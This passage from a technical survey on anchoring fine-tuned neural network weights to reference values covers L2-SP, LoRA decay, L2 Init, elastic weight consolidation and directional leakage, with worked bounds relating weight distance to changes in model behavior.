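A developer can calculate this bound before training by evaluating the original model once on the new data. If the loss is 2 nats per token and λ is 0.1, the bound is √40, or about 6.3. It limits the length of the displacement across all the weights together, so in a model with 7 billion weights, the root-mean-square change per weight is less than 0.0001, although a single weight could in principle account for the whole distance.

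The inequality also gives |δ|² ≤ 2[L(θ_ref) − L(θ)]/λ, so after training the developer can replace L(θ_ref) in the bound with the amount by which the loss on the new data fell. A smaller fall gives a tighter limit on how far the weights can have moved. If the loss fell from 2 nats to 1.5, the bound would tighten to about 3.2.

Gradient descent on the whole dataset meets the condition on the loss if its steps are short enough. Adam can violate it on the first full step, which moves nearly every weight by the learning rate η. For 7 billion weights and η = 0.0001, the total distance is about 8.4, so the penalty alone is (0.1/2) × 8.4² ≈ 3.5, which is more than the starting loss. Gradually raising the learning rate from zero, as most developers do, delays the violation but does not rule it out.

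A separate pull does not qualify either, because it does not minimize the penalized loss. Anyone who relies on this bound therefore has to check the penalized loss during the run. The check has to use the full training set or a large sample of it, because the loss on one small batch may be low by chance.

### Drift from noise alone

The limit of 10 per weight assumes that every step pushes in the same direction. The random steps behind parameter drift partly cancel. Suppose that a weight receives steps of size η with random signs, together with a separate pull. Let s_k be the average of δ_k² over many such weights. A random sign is as likely to add to the displacement as to reduce it, so the cross term averages to zero and

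s_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ)²s_k + η²

Setting s_{k+1} equal to s_k gives s = η²/(2ηλ − η²λ²). When ηλ is small this is almost exactly η/(2λ), so the typical displacement of a weight levels off at

√(η/(2λ))

For a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the result is 0.022.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived this formula for weight decay toward zero under AdamW. They accounted for Adam's averaging of gradients, which spreads the effect of each gradient over several steps without changing its total. The derivation assumes that noise dominates the gradients, but they found its predictions held well in a variety of real networks.

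Luo and colleagues observed the same leveling off with a nonzero reference when they fine-tuned small transformers for up to 10 million steps. Without an anchor, the distance from the pretrained weights kept growing late in the run, roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With a separate pull toward those weights, the distance stopped growing, and it did so sooner and at a smaller value when λ was larger.

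Kosson and colleagues' formula also estimates the size of a model's weights before fine-tuning, since pretraining normally includes decay toward zero. For pretraining at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, it predicts a typical weight of about 0.04. Noise at the fine-tuning settings above can therefore move a weight by more than half its typical size before the anchor stops the drift. If fine-tuning used the same learning rate and λ as pretraining, the anchor would let the weights drift as far from their pretrained values as those values are from zero.

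Few fine-tuning runs last long enough to approach these limits. The table gives the displacement of one weight that starts at its reference value, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Under a steady push, every step has size η and the same sign. For random signs, the table gives the root-mean-square displacement.

| Steps | Steady push, no anchor | Steady push, anchor | Random signs, no anchor | Random signs, anchor |
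|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.022 |

After 3,000 steps the anchor has made almost no difference. The weights are close to their reference values because the run was short. At this learning rate, reducing the time constant to 3,000 steps would require a λ of about 3.3, some 33 times the usual decay value.

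The steady-push columns matter as well as the random ones. Han and colleagues studied the output weights of tokens missing from the new data. These weights receive a steady push, so the noise formula would badly underestimate how far they move.

### LoRA's weight decay as an anchor

In full fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero and away from their pretrained values, but in LoRA it pulls the model back toward the pretrained one. LoRA keeps the pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA, sometimes with a scaling factor on BA. One thin matrix usually starts at zero and the other at random values, as *HRP* (2025) describes, so BA is zero at first and the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Weight decay pulls B and A toward zero, and when either reaches zero, the model uses only W₀ again.

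*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) notes that practical LoRA training typically uses weight decay, so many LoRA users have a weight anchor without choosing one.

The anchor differs from L2-SP in how fast it removes the change to the model. Decay multiplies each of the LoRA factors B and A by 1 − ηλ, so their product shrinks by (1 − ηλ)², about twice as fast as the nominal rate. *LoRA-Muon* (2026), which presents an optimizer for LoRA, corrects this by multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηλ). *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) adopts the same correction.

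The other difference is that a penalty on the factors does not measure the size of the change. *GPart* (2026) shows that half the sum of the squared sizes of A and B is only an upper bound on the size of BA. If A and B are single numbers, for example, B = A = 1 and B = 0.1, A = 10 produce the same change, but the sum of squares is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. GPart trains a set of numbers that maps onto the full weights without distorting distances, so decay on those numbers is exactly an L2-SP penalty.

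In typical runs, LoRA's built-in anchor is extremely weak. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different fine-tuning methods preserve a language model's earlier safety training. It used LoRA with rank 8, a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.1. For two of the tasks, the models were trained on 5,000 examples for three epochs in batches of 5, for a total of 3,000 steps.

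If the decay works as in AdamW, it removes 0.0005 percent of each factor per step at the peak learning rate. Over 3,000 steps this comes to at most 1.5 percent of each factor, or 3 percent of their product. The true figures are about half as large, because the learning rate rose from zero and then fell along a cosine curve. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) attributes the weak decay to the learning rate, which multiplies it. Its method shrinks A early in training at a rate that does not depend on the learning rate.

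The update-size bound is even less informative for LoRA than for ordinary weights. With a decay of 0.1, each entry of B and A can reach about 10. An entry of BA at rank 8 is a sum of eight products of such entries, so it can reach about 800 before any scaling.

### What carries over from control

A separate pull toward the anchor gives a network the most basic part of the leakage guarantee. If the updates are bounded, the weights are ultimately bounded for any data, even without persistent excitation.

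In adaptive control, the bound limits the error |θ − θ*|, which is the distance between the estimate and the correct parameters. A network being fine-tuned has no single correct weight vector, so the bound limits only how far training moves the weights from θ_ref. A developer has both sets of weights and can compute this distance exactly after any run, which a control engineer cannot do when θ* is unknown.

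The network bound also loosens faster as the pull weakens. In control, the disturbance contributes D/√σ to the bound on the parameter error, so a hundredfold reduction in σ makes that contribution ten times larger. The same reduction in λ makes G/λ a hundred times larger. The control bound grows more slowly because, in a linear model, the learning term opposes parameter errors and offsets part of the disturbance. The proof for a network has to allow for every update pushing away from the reference.

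Projection directly keeps the weights within a chosen distance of their pretrained values. In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) set a maximum distance for each layer. After every update, their method moves any layer that has exceeded its limit straight back toward its pretrained weights until it reaches the limit. The limit therefore holds for any optimizer, learning rate or length of run. They argue that penalties give weaker assurance, and that the equivalence between penalties and hard limits in linear models fails for deep networks. They also report that the projected networks performed better than the penalized ones.

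## Choosing the reference weights and weighting the pull

A bound on the distance from θ_ref is only as useful as θ_ref. Four references are common. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, L2-SP pulls them toward the pretrained weights, and L2 Init pulls them toward the network's random initial weights. A developer who updates a model repeatedly can also pull the weights toward those of the last version that passed its tests.

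### Zero or the pretrained weights

Li and colleagues compared L2-SP with weight decay on image classifiers. They took networks trained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) or Places 365 (photographs of scenes) and fine-tuned them on smaller collections with 30 to 100 training images per class. They then reattached the original output layer to measure how much accuracy each network had lost on its first task. The table gives accuracy in percent and losses in percentage points.

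| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Old-task loss, weight decay | Old-task loss, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP did better on both tasks in every row. The network for indoor scenes had started with 54.7 percent accuracy on Places 365, so it lost more than two fifths of its original accuracy with weight decay. Li and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty for the new task alone, so L2-SP preserved accuracy on the old task without being tuned to do so.

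L2-SP does not always help the new task. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on four image datasets. Compared with weight decay, L2-SP raised accuracy from 83.7 to 84.5 percent on Caltech 256, which closely resembles ImageNet. It lowered accuracy from 94.6 to 94.4 percent on car models and from 93.8 to 93.3 percent on aircraft models. On a texture dataset, which is very unlike ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 77.3 to 78.3 percent. The differences for cars and textures are not much larger than the variation between runs.

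The textures result suggests that visual similarity is a poor guide to whether L2-SP will help. Plested and colleagues found a better guide by comparing a network trained from scratch with a pretrained network with frozen internal features. Training from scratch was about 29 points better for cars and aircraft, but 16 points worse for Caltech 256 and 8 for textures. L2-SP therefore helped where the pretrained weights already suited the new task.

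The formula for leakage bias predicts this pattern. Suppose that along some direction the new task's loss has its minimum at θ* and curvature h, meaning that the loss rises by h/2 times the squared distance from θ*. With h in place of φ² and λ in place of σ, the formula becomes

θ − θ* = [λ/(h + λ)](θ_ref − θ*)

Li and colleagues derived the same mixture of θ* and θ_ref for a quadratic approximation of a network's loss. The pull therefore harms performance on the new task more when the reference is farther from the best weights. The car and aircraft collections also needed learning rates about ten times as high as the other two. Plested and colleagues took this as a sign that the best weights for cars and aircraft were farther from the pretrained ones.

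Plested and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by pulling the lower layers toward their pretrained values and the upper layers toward zero. This brought accuracy on cars and aircraft about level with weight decay, but they measured only the new task. A developer who wants to preserve old behavior uses the anchor to bias the weights toward their pretrained values, and the last two columns of the table show how much old behavior can be lost with a pull toward zero.

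### The initial random weights

A network that trains on one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed L2 Init to prevent it. The penalty has the same form as L2-SP, but the reference is the network's random initial weights.

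When a weight no longer matters for fitting recent data, L2 Init returns it to its starting value, so that it can be used to fit something new. Blažič and colleagues treated this kind of forgetting as a defect of leakage, but it is the purpose of L2 Init.

Kumar and colleagues trained small networks on five sequences of image tasks, the longest with 500 tasks. L2 Init was among the three best methods on all five. Weight decay preserved the ability to learn on two but did poorly on the other three. One possible reason is that a pull toward zero tends to reduce the rank of the weight matrices, making their rows nearly redundant, whereas random starting matrices have full rank.

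The random reference also has to stay fixed. When Kumar and colleagues drew a new one at every step, performance was much worse. The draws average to zero, so that variant amounts to weight decay with added noise.

L2 Init does not protect earlier tasks, and Kumar and colleagues did not study forgetting. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, used it where forgetting is less of a concern because the old data remain available. They trained a network on 70 classes of images and then continued training it on those classes plus 30 new ones. Plain continued training reached 65.3 percent accuracy, slightly less than the 65.9 percent of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes. With L2 Init, continued training reached 68.6 percent and needed about 60 percent as many steps to match the network trained from scratch.

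Most of that gain does not require an old model. When Verwimp and colleagues added L2 Init to training from scratch, accuracy rose to 67.9 percent. In continued training, the penalty also removes the handicap of starting from weights that have already specialized.

### The last approved model

A developer who updates a model every month may want to anchor each update to the version that passed the last review, since that version contains everything learned so far, but this lets the weights move further from the original with each update. Suppose each update can move the weights by at most 0.5 percent of the length of the original weight vector. After 12 updates of that size, the weights are 6 percent away from the original if every update points in the same direction, or 0.5 × √12, about 1.7 percent, if the updates are at right angles to one another. If every update were anchored to the original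 weights, the distance would still be at most 0.5 percent.

Under a steady push of size g, the weights move g/λ from the reference before the anchor's pull balances the push. Moving the reference to that point reduces the pull to zero, and the same push can then carry the weights another g/λ. If the reference is reset this way at each update, the weights can keep drifting even though each update stays within its own bound. A review that compares each candidate only with its predecessor may also miss a loss that is small at every update.

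A fixed reference also has a drawback, because everything the model learns over the year must fit within the same 0.5 percent. One compromise is to pull the weights toward the last approved model and use projection to cap their total distance from the original.

### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP pulls equally hard on every weight, although old behavior depends much more on some weights than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* to take these differences into account.

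The derivation starts with a network that has learned an old task A and reached weights θ_A, where the old loss L_A has a minimum. Near a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first term of a Taylor expansion that changes with θ is quadratic:

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A at θ_A. If the developer had H, they could add this expression to the loss of a new task B, and training would behave much like training on both tasks, without needing the old data. But H has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, so it ignores interactions between weights.

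EWC estimates each diagonal entry with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a weight:

F_i = average of [∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ_i]²

The average runs over old inputs x, with outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities. A squared first derivative can replace a second derivative because the two have the same average under those probabilities. For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". The average of the squares is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The second derivative of the prediction loss is also p(1 − p).

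Training on task B then minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_A,i)²

L2-SP is the special case in which every F_i equals 1. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, gives the derivation in Bayesian terms, with the number of old training examples in place of λ. In practice, developers tune λ.

### A worked example with two directions

Suppose the old task has curvature 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and that EWC estimates these values correctly. The new task has curvature 1 in both directions, and its best weights lie a distance of 1 from θ_A in each. With λ = 1, training stops in each direction after moving a distance of

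m = 1/(1 + λF)

EWC therefore moves 1/5 = 0.20 in the important direction and 1/1.01 = 0.99 in the unimportant one. A uniform pull of strength 1 moves 0.5 in each. The resulting increases in the old task's loss are

EWC: ½(4 × 0.20² + 0.01 × 0.99²) ≈ 0.085

Uniform pull: ½(4 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.50

This comparison slightly favors EWC because EWC learns less of the new task at this setting. The table therefore also includes a uniform pull of strength 1.3, which gives the same new-task loss as EWC.

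| Pull | Moves in the two directions | Total distance | Rise in old-task loss | Remaining new-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Uniform, strength 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Uniform, strength 1.3 | 0.43 and 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| EWC | 0.20 and 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.085 | 0.32 |

EWC performs as well as the other model on the new task and does less than a quarter as much damage to the old one, even though it moves the weights farther from θ_A. Choosing the model closer to θ_A would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

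Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar contrast with handwritten digits. Each task used the same images with the pixels shuffled differently. Under a uniform pull, the network kept much of its accuracy on the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned three tasks in a row and still did well on the earlier ones.

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) likewise found that Fisher weighting did significantly better than a uniform pull in three continual-learning setups. It also tested a measure of importance that takes less computation, the running average of squared gradients that optimizers such as Adam already keep. This measure did slightly better than the Fisher information.

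The advantage was much smaller when Li and colleagues added Fisher weighting to L2-SP. The weighting reduced the loss of old-task accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points and did not improve accuracy on the new task. Plain L2-SP had already limited the loss to about 5 points or less, so there was little left to prevent.

### EWC over a series of tasks

When a third task arrives, the developer has two earlier sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, and must choose a reference again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a penalty around each. Huszár showed that the derivation supports only one penalty, centered on the latest weights, with the importance values from all earlier tasks added together.

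Using a separate penalty for each task can count an earlier task twice, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the loss for task A is lowest at 0 and the loss for task B is lowest at 1, both with curvature 1. Training on B with an EWC penalty for A ends at 0.5. The sum of the two losses also has its minimum at 0.5, with curvature 2, so a single penalty of strength 2 around 0.5 reproduces the sum exactly. Separate penalties of strength 1 around 0 and 0.5 have the same total strength, but together they pull toward 0.25 because 0.5 is already a compromise with A.

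A moving reference can therefore protect old tasks if the pull gets stronger with every move, but later tasks then have less influence. If every task has the same curvature, task t moves the weight only 1/t of the way toward its own best value. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for fixed-size networks trained with EWC, in which the share of new information that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

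### Directional leakage

EWC sets the strength of the pull from the old data. Hovd and Bitmead set it from the current data in a method they call directional leakage, which they designed to stop drift without biasing the estimate. Their update, in the notation used here, is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − γ_k P e_k φ_k + r P⊥(θ_ref − θ_k)

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in directions the current data determine, and P⊥ keeps the rest. Learning acts only through P. Leakage acts only through P⊥, so it does not pull against the data. At each step, it removes a fraction r (between 0 and 1) of the distance to the reference in the undetermined directions.

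To find P, Hovd and Bitmead add up φφᵀ over a window of recent measurements and compute the singular vectors of the sum, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly the data excite them. They keep the top-ranked directions. Each sine wave in the input determines two parameters, so an input made of m sine waves requires 2m directions.

They tested the method on the two examples they had used to demonstrate drift. With a constant input, the estimate settled at a point on the line of values that give the correct steady-state gain and did not drift significantly from there. Ordinary leakage would generally have pulled it off the line and made the gain wrong. In the five-parameter example, the estimates fluctuated with the measurement noise but did not drift.

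Directional leakage doesn't prevent every burst. Before the estimate settles, it can pass through values that make the controller issue enormous commands, so Hovd and Bitmead suggest adding projection where this is a serious concern. The method also needs a clear division between determined and undetermined directions. Knowing the number of sine waves provides that division, but a fine-tuning dataset has no comparable number to set it.

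EWC and directional leakage apply their pulls in different directions:

| Data that determine the direction | EWC | Directional leakage | Uniform pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | Pulls | Pulls | Pulls |
| Old and new data | Pulls | No pull | Pulls |
| New data only | No pull | No pull | Pulls |
| Neither | No pull | Pulls | Pulls |

Directional leakage does not protect the old task where it conflicts with the new one. In the worked example, the new data determine both directions, so the weights would move the full distance in each and the old-task loss would rise by 2.0. Directional leakage also would not stop the forgetting that Han and colleagues traced to tokens missing from the new data, because the new data push steadily on those tokens' output weights.

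EWC has the opposite gap, because it supplies no pull in directions that neither dataset determines, and noise there can cause the drift that leakage was meant to stop. The bounds on distance fail in those directions too. If a program applies the EWC pull separately from a bounded update, the bound for each weight is proportional to 1/(λF_i), which is infinite when F_i is zero. Adding a small uniform pull to EWC restores a bound. Huszár's derivation includes such a pull, since weight decay during the original training adds a constant to every weight's importance.

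### Where the importance estimates fail

EWC protects old behavior only as well as F_i measures each weight's importance, and ignoring interactions between weights can make that measure badly wrong. Suppose the old loss is half the square of the sum of 100 weight displacements. Each weight then has importance 1. If every weight moves by 0.1, the sum is 10 and the loss rises by 50, but the EWC penalty (with λ = 1) is only 0.5. If half the weights move by −0.1 instead, the sum is zero and the loss does not change, yet the penalty is still 0.5. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) accounted for interactions between weights and reported considerably higher accuracy, especially over long series of datasets.

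Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the importance estimates on a network trained to play an Atari game. They added noise to the weights only in directions that had no importance according to the Fisher information. If the estimates were accurate, the score should not have changed, but it fell as much as when they spread the noise across all weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that EWC was overconfident about which weights do not matter.

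The quadratic approximation also holds only near θ_A. If the one-weight model gives the correct answer "yes" with probability 0.999, the importance is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Reducing θ by 13.8 lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.001 and raises the loss by 6.9 nats. The quadratic approximation predicts a rise of less than 0.1, so EWC barely resists a change that reverses the answer.

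Many implementations make this worse by using the empirical Fisher, which uses only the correct label from the training data instead of averaging over the model's own predictions. In the same example, it gives an importance of (1 − 0.999)², or one millionth, and predicts a rise of about 0.0001. The examples that a model has learned best therefore contribute least to its protection. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the importance of a classifier's output weights vanishes in this way when the model is confident and correct.

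In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) traces the problem to the size of each example's loss gradient at the model's output. High-loss examples, including mislabeled ones, have large gradients and so dominate the importance estimate. Wiest divides out this size so that well-learned examples count as much as the others. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, the correction raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

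In some cases the penalty has almost no effect. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an EWC penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the data loss when the importance was computed after training had converged. Computing the importance at the tenth epoch, while the gradients were still substantial, made the penalty large enough to have an effect. However, this departs from the derivation, which assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss.

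A reported λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the importance was computed. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five methods. On a series of five small image tasks, accuracy was 84.9 percent with the exact calculation, 83.3 percent with the empirical Fisher, and 69.5 percent without EWC. Using only 500 examples per task for the exact calculation gave 84.6 percent.

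The best λ varied far more than the accuracy. Popular libraries square the combined gradient of a batch, in which the gradients of individual examples have partly canceled. On a simpler series of tasks, this method needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. van de Ven therefore advises against copying λ from another paper.

Even an exact calculation of importance reflects only the data used for it. If those data don't include a behavior, the weights that matter to it can receive an importance near zero, and EWC will then leave them almost free to move. For example, a developer who wants to preserve refusals of harmful requests needs to include such requests when estimating importance.

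### EWC in language models

A language model's original training data are often unavailable, so developers have to estimate importance from other data. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They trained all the weights of Gemma2 2B, a small open model, on Lithuanian web text and compared λ = 0 with five values from 100 to 10¹².

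Without EWC, the model's accuracy on English benchmarks dropped significantly. With EWC, it kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved its Lithuanian performance on five. Preserving its ability to solve school mathematics problems required a λ above one million. With λ at 10¹², the model barely changed, so it learned little Lithuanian.

The mathematics result is encouraging because those problems come from a different benchmark than MMLU, which was used to estimate importance. But MMLU also contains mathematics questions, and all seven benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with a uniform pull or any other method, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much the weighting contributed.

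EWC can also preserve what a model learned in one stage of fine-tuning during the next. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to steer a robot from camera images. The first stage taught it to keep more distance from people than from objects, and the second taught it to slow down or stop before a collision. During the second stage, they used EWC with the final weights from the first stage as the reference, and estimated each weight's importance from scenes with no imminent danger. Performance in such scenes degraded by 3.6 percent, compared with 25 percent without EWC.

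As further protection besides the anchor, Wang and colleagues gave the part of the model that chooses actions direct access to features from a middle layer. With an ordinary LoRA setup, the second stage reduced the model's accuracy at treating people and objects differently to 41 percent. The added connection alone raised this to 74 percent, and the full method, with EWC, reached 93 percent.

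## From a bound on weights to a bound on behavior

In adaptive control, a single Lyapunov function bounds both the plant's state and the parameter error, but weight anchoring bounds only the weights' distance from θ_ref. Deriving a bound on the outputs from that distance is simple for a linear model and much harder for a deep network.

### Linear models

If a model's output is θᵀφ, moving the parameters by δ changes the output by δᵀφ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

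|δᵀφ| ≤ |δ||φ|

The output therefore changes by at most the parameter distance times the length of the input, and an input parallel to δ reaches this limit.

This also limits when an answer can change. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and the answer changes when the margin falls below zero. If θᵀφ is the margin, its value is 6 and the input vector φ has length 10, the answer stays correct as long as the parameters move less than 0.6. A developer can calculate this limit without knowing which direction the parameters will move or what data they will be trained on.

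### The worst case in a deep network

Each layer of a deep network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two vectors. A matrix's gain is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Suppose the network has L weight matrices W_l, each with a gain of at most g, and fine-tuning adds to each W_l a matrix Δ_l with a gain of at most d.

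Give the original and fine-tuned networks the same input x, and let u_l and v_l be their outputs after layer l. Before the ReLU, the two networks differ at layer l by

W_l(v_{l−1} − u_{l−1}) + Δ_l v_{l−1}

The first term is the difference inherited from earlier layers, which this layer can multiply by up to g. The second term is the new difference that comes from changing this layer. Its length is at most d|v_{l−1}|, and |v_{l−1}| is at most (g + d)^(l−1)|x|. Working from the first layer to the last gives

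|v_L − u_L| ≤ [(g + d)^L − g^L]|x|

*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) uses the same kind of layer-by-layer induction for networks without nonlinear functions.

For 32 layers with g = 2, d = 0.02 and an input of length 1, the bound is 2.02³² − 2³², or about 1.6 billion. A language model's scores for possible next tokens usually differ by tens at most, so this bound is too large to rule out any realistic change in them.

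The bound is nevertheless correct, and some networks reach it. Suppose every matrix doubles its input and fine-tuning adds 0.02 to the first diagonal entry of each. For an input of 1 followed by zeros, the output then changes by exactly 2.02³² − 2³². Only 32 weights have changed, by a total distance of 0.11. The distance bound calculated earlier from a loss of 2 nats and λ = 0.1 was 6.3, more than 50 times as large.

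A stronger anchor cannot fix this. To reduce the output bound to 1, each Δ_l would need a gain below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is less than the rounding error of a typical weight stored in 32 bits. Reducing the layers' gain lowers the bound far more. With g = 1 and the same changes of 0.02, the bound is 0.88.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models with low gain, meaning that the output changes little per unit of change in the input. They limited every weight matrix throughout training and calculated an upper bound on the gain. Gain also matters for weight changes, because a change in an early layer reaches the output through all the later ones. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained model. When they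 loosened the limits enough to match the unconstrained model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

On a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, the largest activation in that last model was only 160. The worst case requires an input that lines up with the most strongly amplified direction in every layer, and ordinary text did not come close to doing so. This gap is one reason to constrain activations as well as weights.

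A bound on relative change looks better at first. In the example with 32 doubling layers, the original output is 4.3 billion, so a change of 1.6 billion is 37 percent. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, proved that the relative change is at most

(1 + s)^L − 1

if every layer changes by a fraction s of its size and every matrix stretches all directions equally. For s = 0.01 and L = 32, this gives the same 37 percent. But if the matrices stretch some directions twice as much as others, their theorem multiplies the bound by 4³², about 2 × 10¹⁹.

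Depth also matters in practice. Bernstein and colleagues trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network to classify handwritten digits, then moved all the weights along the gradient by increasing amounts. The 16-layer network's loss grew roughly exponentially with the relative size of the change, while the 2-layer network's loss grew much less.

### Equal distances, unequal changes

The worst-case bound is loose partly because weight distance is a poor measure of how much a function has changed. A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let its output be

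w₂ ReLU(w₁x)

and let the reference weights be (1, 1). For a positive input x, the output is w₁w₂x.

| Weights | Distance from (1, 1) | Output for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | x |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.12 | x |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 2.25x |

Moving to (2, 0.5) leaves the output unchanged for every input. Moving to (1.5, 1.5) covers less distance but more than doubles the output for positive inputs. L2-SP penalizes the harmless move 2.5 times as much as the harmful one. EWC does the same here, because the two weights have equal importance at (1, 1) and EWC ignores the interaction between them.

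Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of any hidden unit in a ReLU network by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026). The weights can therefore move arbitrarily far with no effect on behavior. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) conclude that any bound based on ordinary weight distance can be arbitrarily pessimistic.

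Their alternative compares the products of weights along each path from input to output. The two-weight network has one path, whose product stays at 1 in the harmless move and rises from 1 to 2.25 in the harmful one. For x = 1, the change in the product equals the change in output. The bound assumes no weight changes sign. It also excludes attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, so it doesn't cover current language models.

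In language models, the effect of a given distance depends heavily on the kind of training. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where F is the full matrix of Fisher information, including the interactions that EWC leaves out. Shiromani calculated this quantity for the weight changes in several released models and divided it by the average for random changes of the same size.

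| Training stage | Effect relative to a random change of equal size |
|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO | 378 to 22,570 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because KL divergence grows with the square of distance, a random change would have to be about 150 times as long to produce the same divergence as the most consequential DPO update. A developer who set a safe distance by adding random noise to the weights would therefore set it far too large for DPO. The ratios describe small moves in each direction, and in most of Shiromani's fine-tuning runs they fell as the weights moved farther.

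Weight distance is also a weak predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Across many runs, that accuracy sometimes held after large weight changes and sometimes fell after small ones. The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34 percent of the variation in forgetting, and a Fisher-weighted distance explained 58 percent. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent.

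*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) reports a similar mismatch during ordinary training of an image classifier. For most of the run, the farther the weights moved in a pass through the data, the less the outputs tended to change.

### Guarantees within a small region

A bound for one network near its reference weights can be much tighter than a bound for every possible network. Suppose that within a distance r of θ_ref, moving the weights by one unit changes the outputs on the training data by at most K. Such a number is called a Lipschitz constant. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used one to analyze training with a squared loss and an L2-SP penalty. If E is the length of the vector of initial errors on the training data, their result for very short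 steps is

|θ − θ_ref| ≤ 2KE/λ

This is the earlier bound from the size of the updates, with G = 2KE as the limit on the gradient. It applies if λ is large enough that the right-hand side is at most r.

Multiplying by a Lipschitz constant again turns the distance into a limit on behavior. If the outputs on a set of protected inputs have their own constant K′ in the same region, they change by at most

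2KK′E/λ

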